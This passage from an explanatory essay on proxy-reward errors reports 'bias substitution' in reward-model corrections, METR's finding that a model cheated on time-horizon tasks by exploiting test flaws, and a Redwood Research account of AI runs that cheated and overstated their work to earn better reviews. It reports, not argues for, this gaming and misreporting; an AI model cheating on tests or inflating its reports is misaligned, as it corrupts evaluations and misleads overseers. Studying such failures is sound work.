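If accuracy on open-ended questions is taken as the true value, then the true value fell below its starting level, which an independent error can't cause. This is some of the most direct evidence that the error isn't independent of true value, but it has two weaknesses. The TriviaQA questions weren't the prompts used in training, so the fall also depends on how the training carried over to new prompts. Accuracy is also only one part of what makes an answer good, so the overall value of the answers might have fallen less or not at all.

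Lamparth and colleagues call this outcome "bias substitution", because suppressing one property shifts the optimisation towards others. They prove that scores on a fixed benchmark can't distinguish it from a successful correction, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every answer. The benchmark's answers don't come from the newly optimised model, so they may not contain the errors it learns to exploit. They examined 30 published corrections and found none with the evidence needed to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising a model against the corrected reward and then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and agreement of its answers.

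### A benchmark score that depends on cheating

The proxy need not be a reward model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

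| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard practice is to count cheating as failure.

If true value means solving tasks as intended, cheating raises the proxy without adding true value, and here it multiplied the estimate by more than 20. But 11.3 hours may not be the true value either. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly, in which case counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Undetected cheating still counts as success, which overstates the model's ability.

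The errors were also concentrated in some of the tasks that matter most for measuring a long time horizon. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating.

METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the gap might differ in another test. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

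### Work that looks better and accomplishes less

METR's figures don't show whether the attempts that involved cheating would otherwise have been good or bad. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) bears on that question. Its author gave long, difficult tasks to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and had other instances of the AI review the results. The quality that reviewers reported could be surprisingly poorly correlated with actual progress. The author attributes this partly to runs that cheated and overstated their work, which accomplished less but looked better.

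A poor correlation alone would not show that the error depends on true value, since independent noise in the reviews could cause it. But if runs that accomplish less receive larger undeserved bonuses, the error is negatively related to true value. This resembles competition for a fixed budget, where effort spent on appearance can't be spent on substance, although the post doesn't establish that this is the cause.

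Whether selecting the best-reviewed run then does harm depends on how much real progress shows in the reviews. Suppose a fifth of runs cheat. They average 2 points of progress and a review score of 7, while honest runs average 5 points of progress and a score of 6. Average progress across all runs is 4.4. The table compares two possibilities, with a random normal error of standard deviation 1 in each review:

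| Progress among runs of the same kind | Slope of error on true value | Average progress of runs scoring at least 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not vary | −1.33 | 3.1 |
| Varies with a standard deviation of 1, and reviews reflect it | −0.79 | 4.8 |

When all honest runs are equally good, selecting the runs with the best reviews mostly selects for cheating and lowers average progress. But selection raises average progress when reviewers can also tell good honest work from mediocre honest work. The error tends to fall as true value rises in both cases, but the slope is below −1 only in the first.

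The Redwood Research author offers a personal impression, not a measurement, and says the tasks were unusual because they were often hard to check and the AI worked on them for long periods without supervision. The author expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with close human involvement, and gives about a 70% chance that this specific behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year. The author thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what counts as good work. Reviewers also missed cheating more often when their instructions didn't tell them to look for it, so the size of the error depends partly on how carefully someone designs the review.
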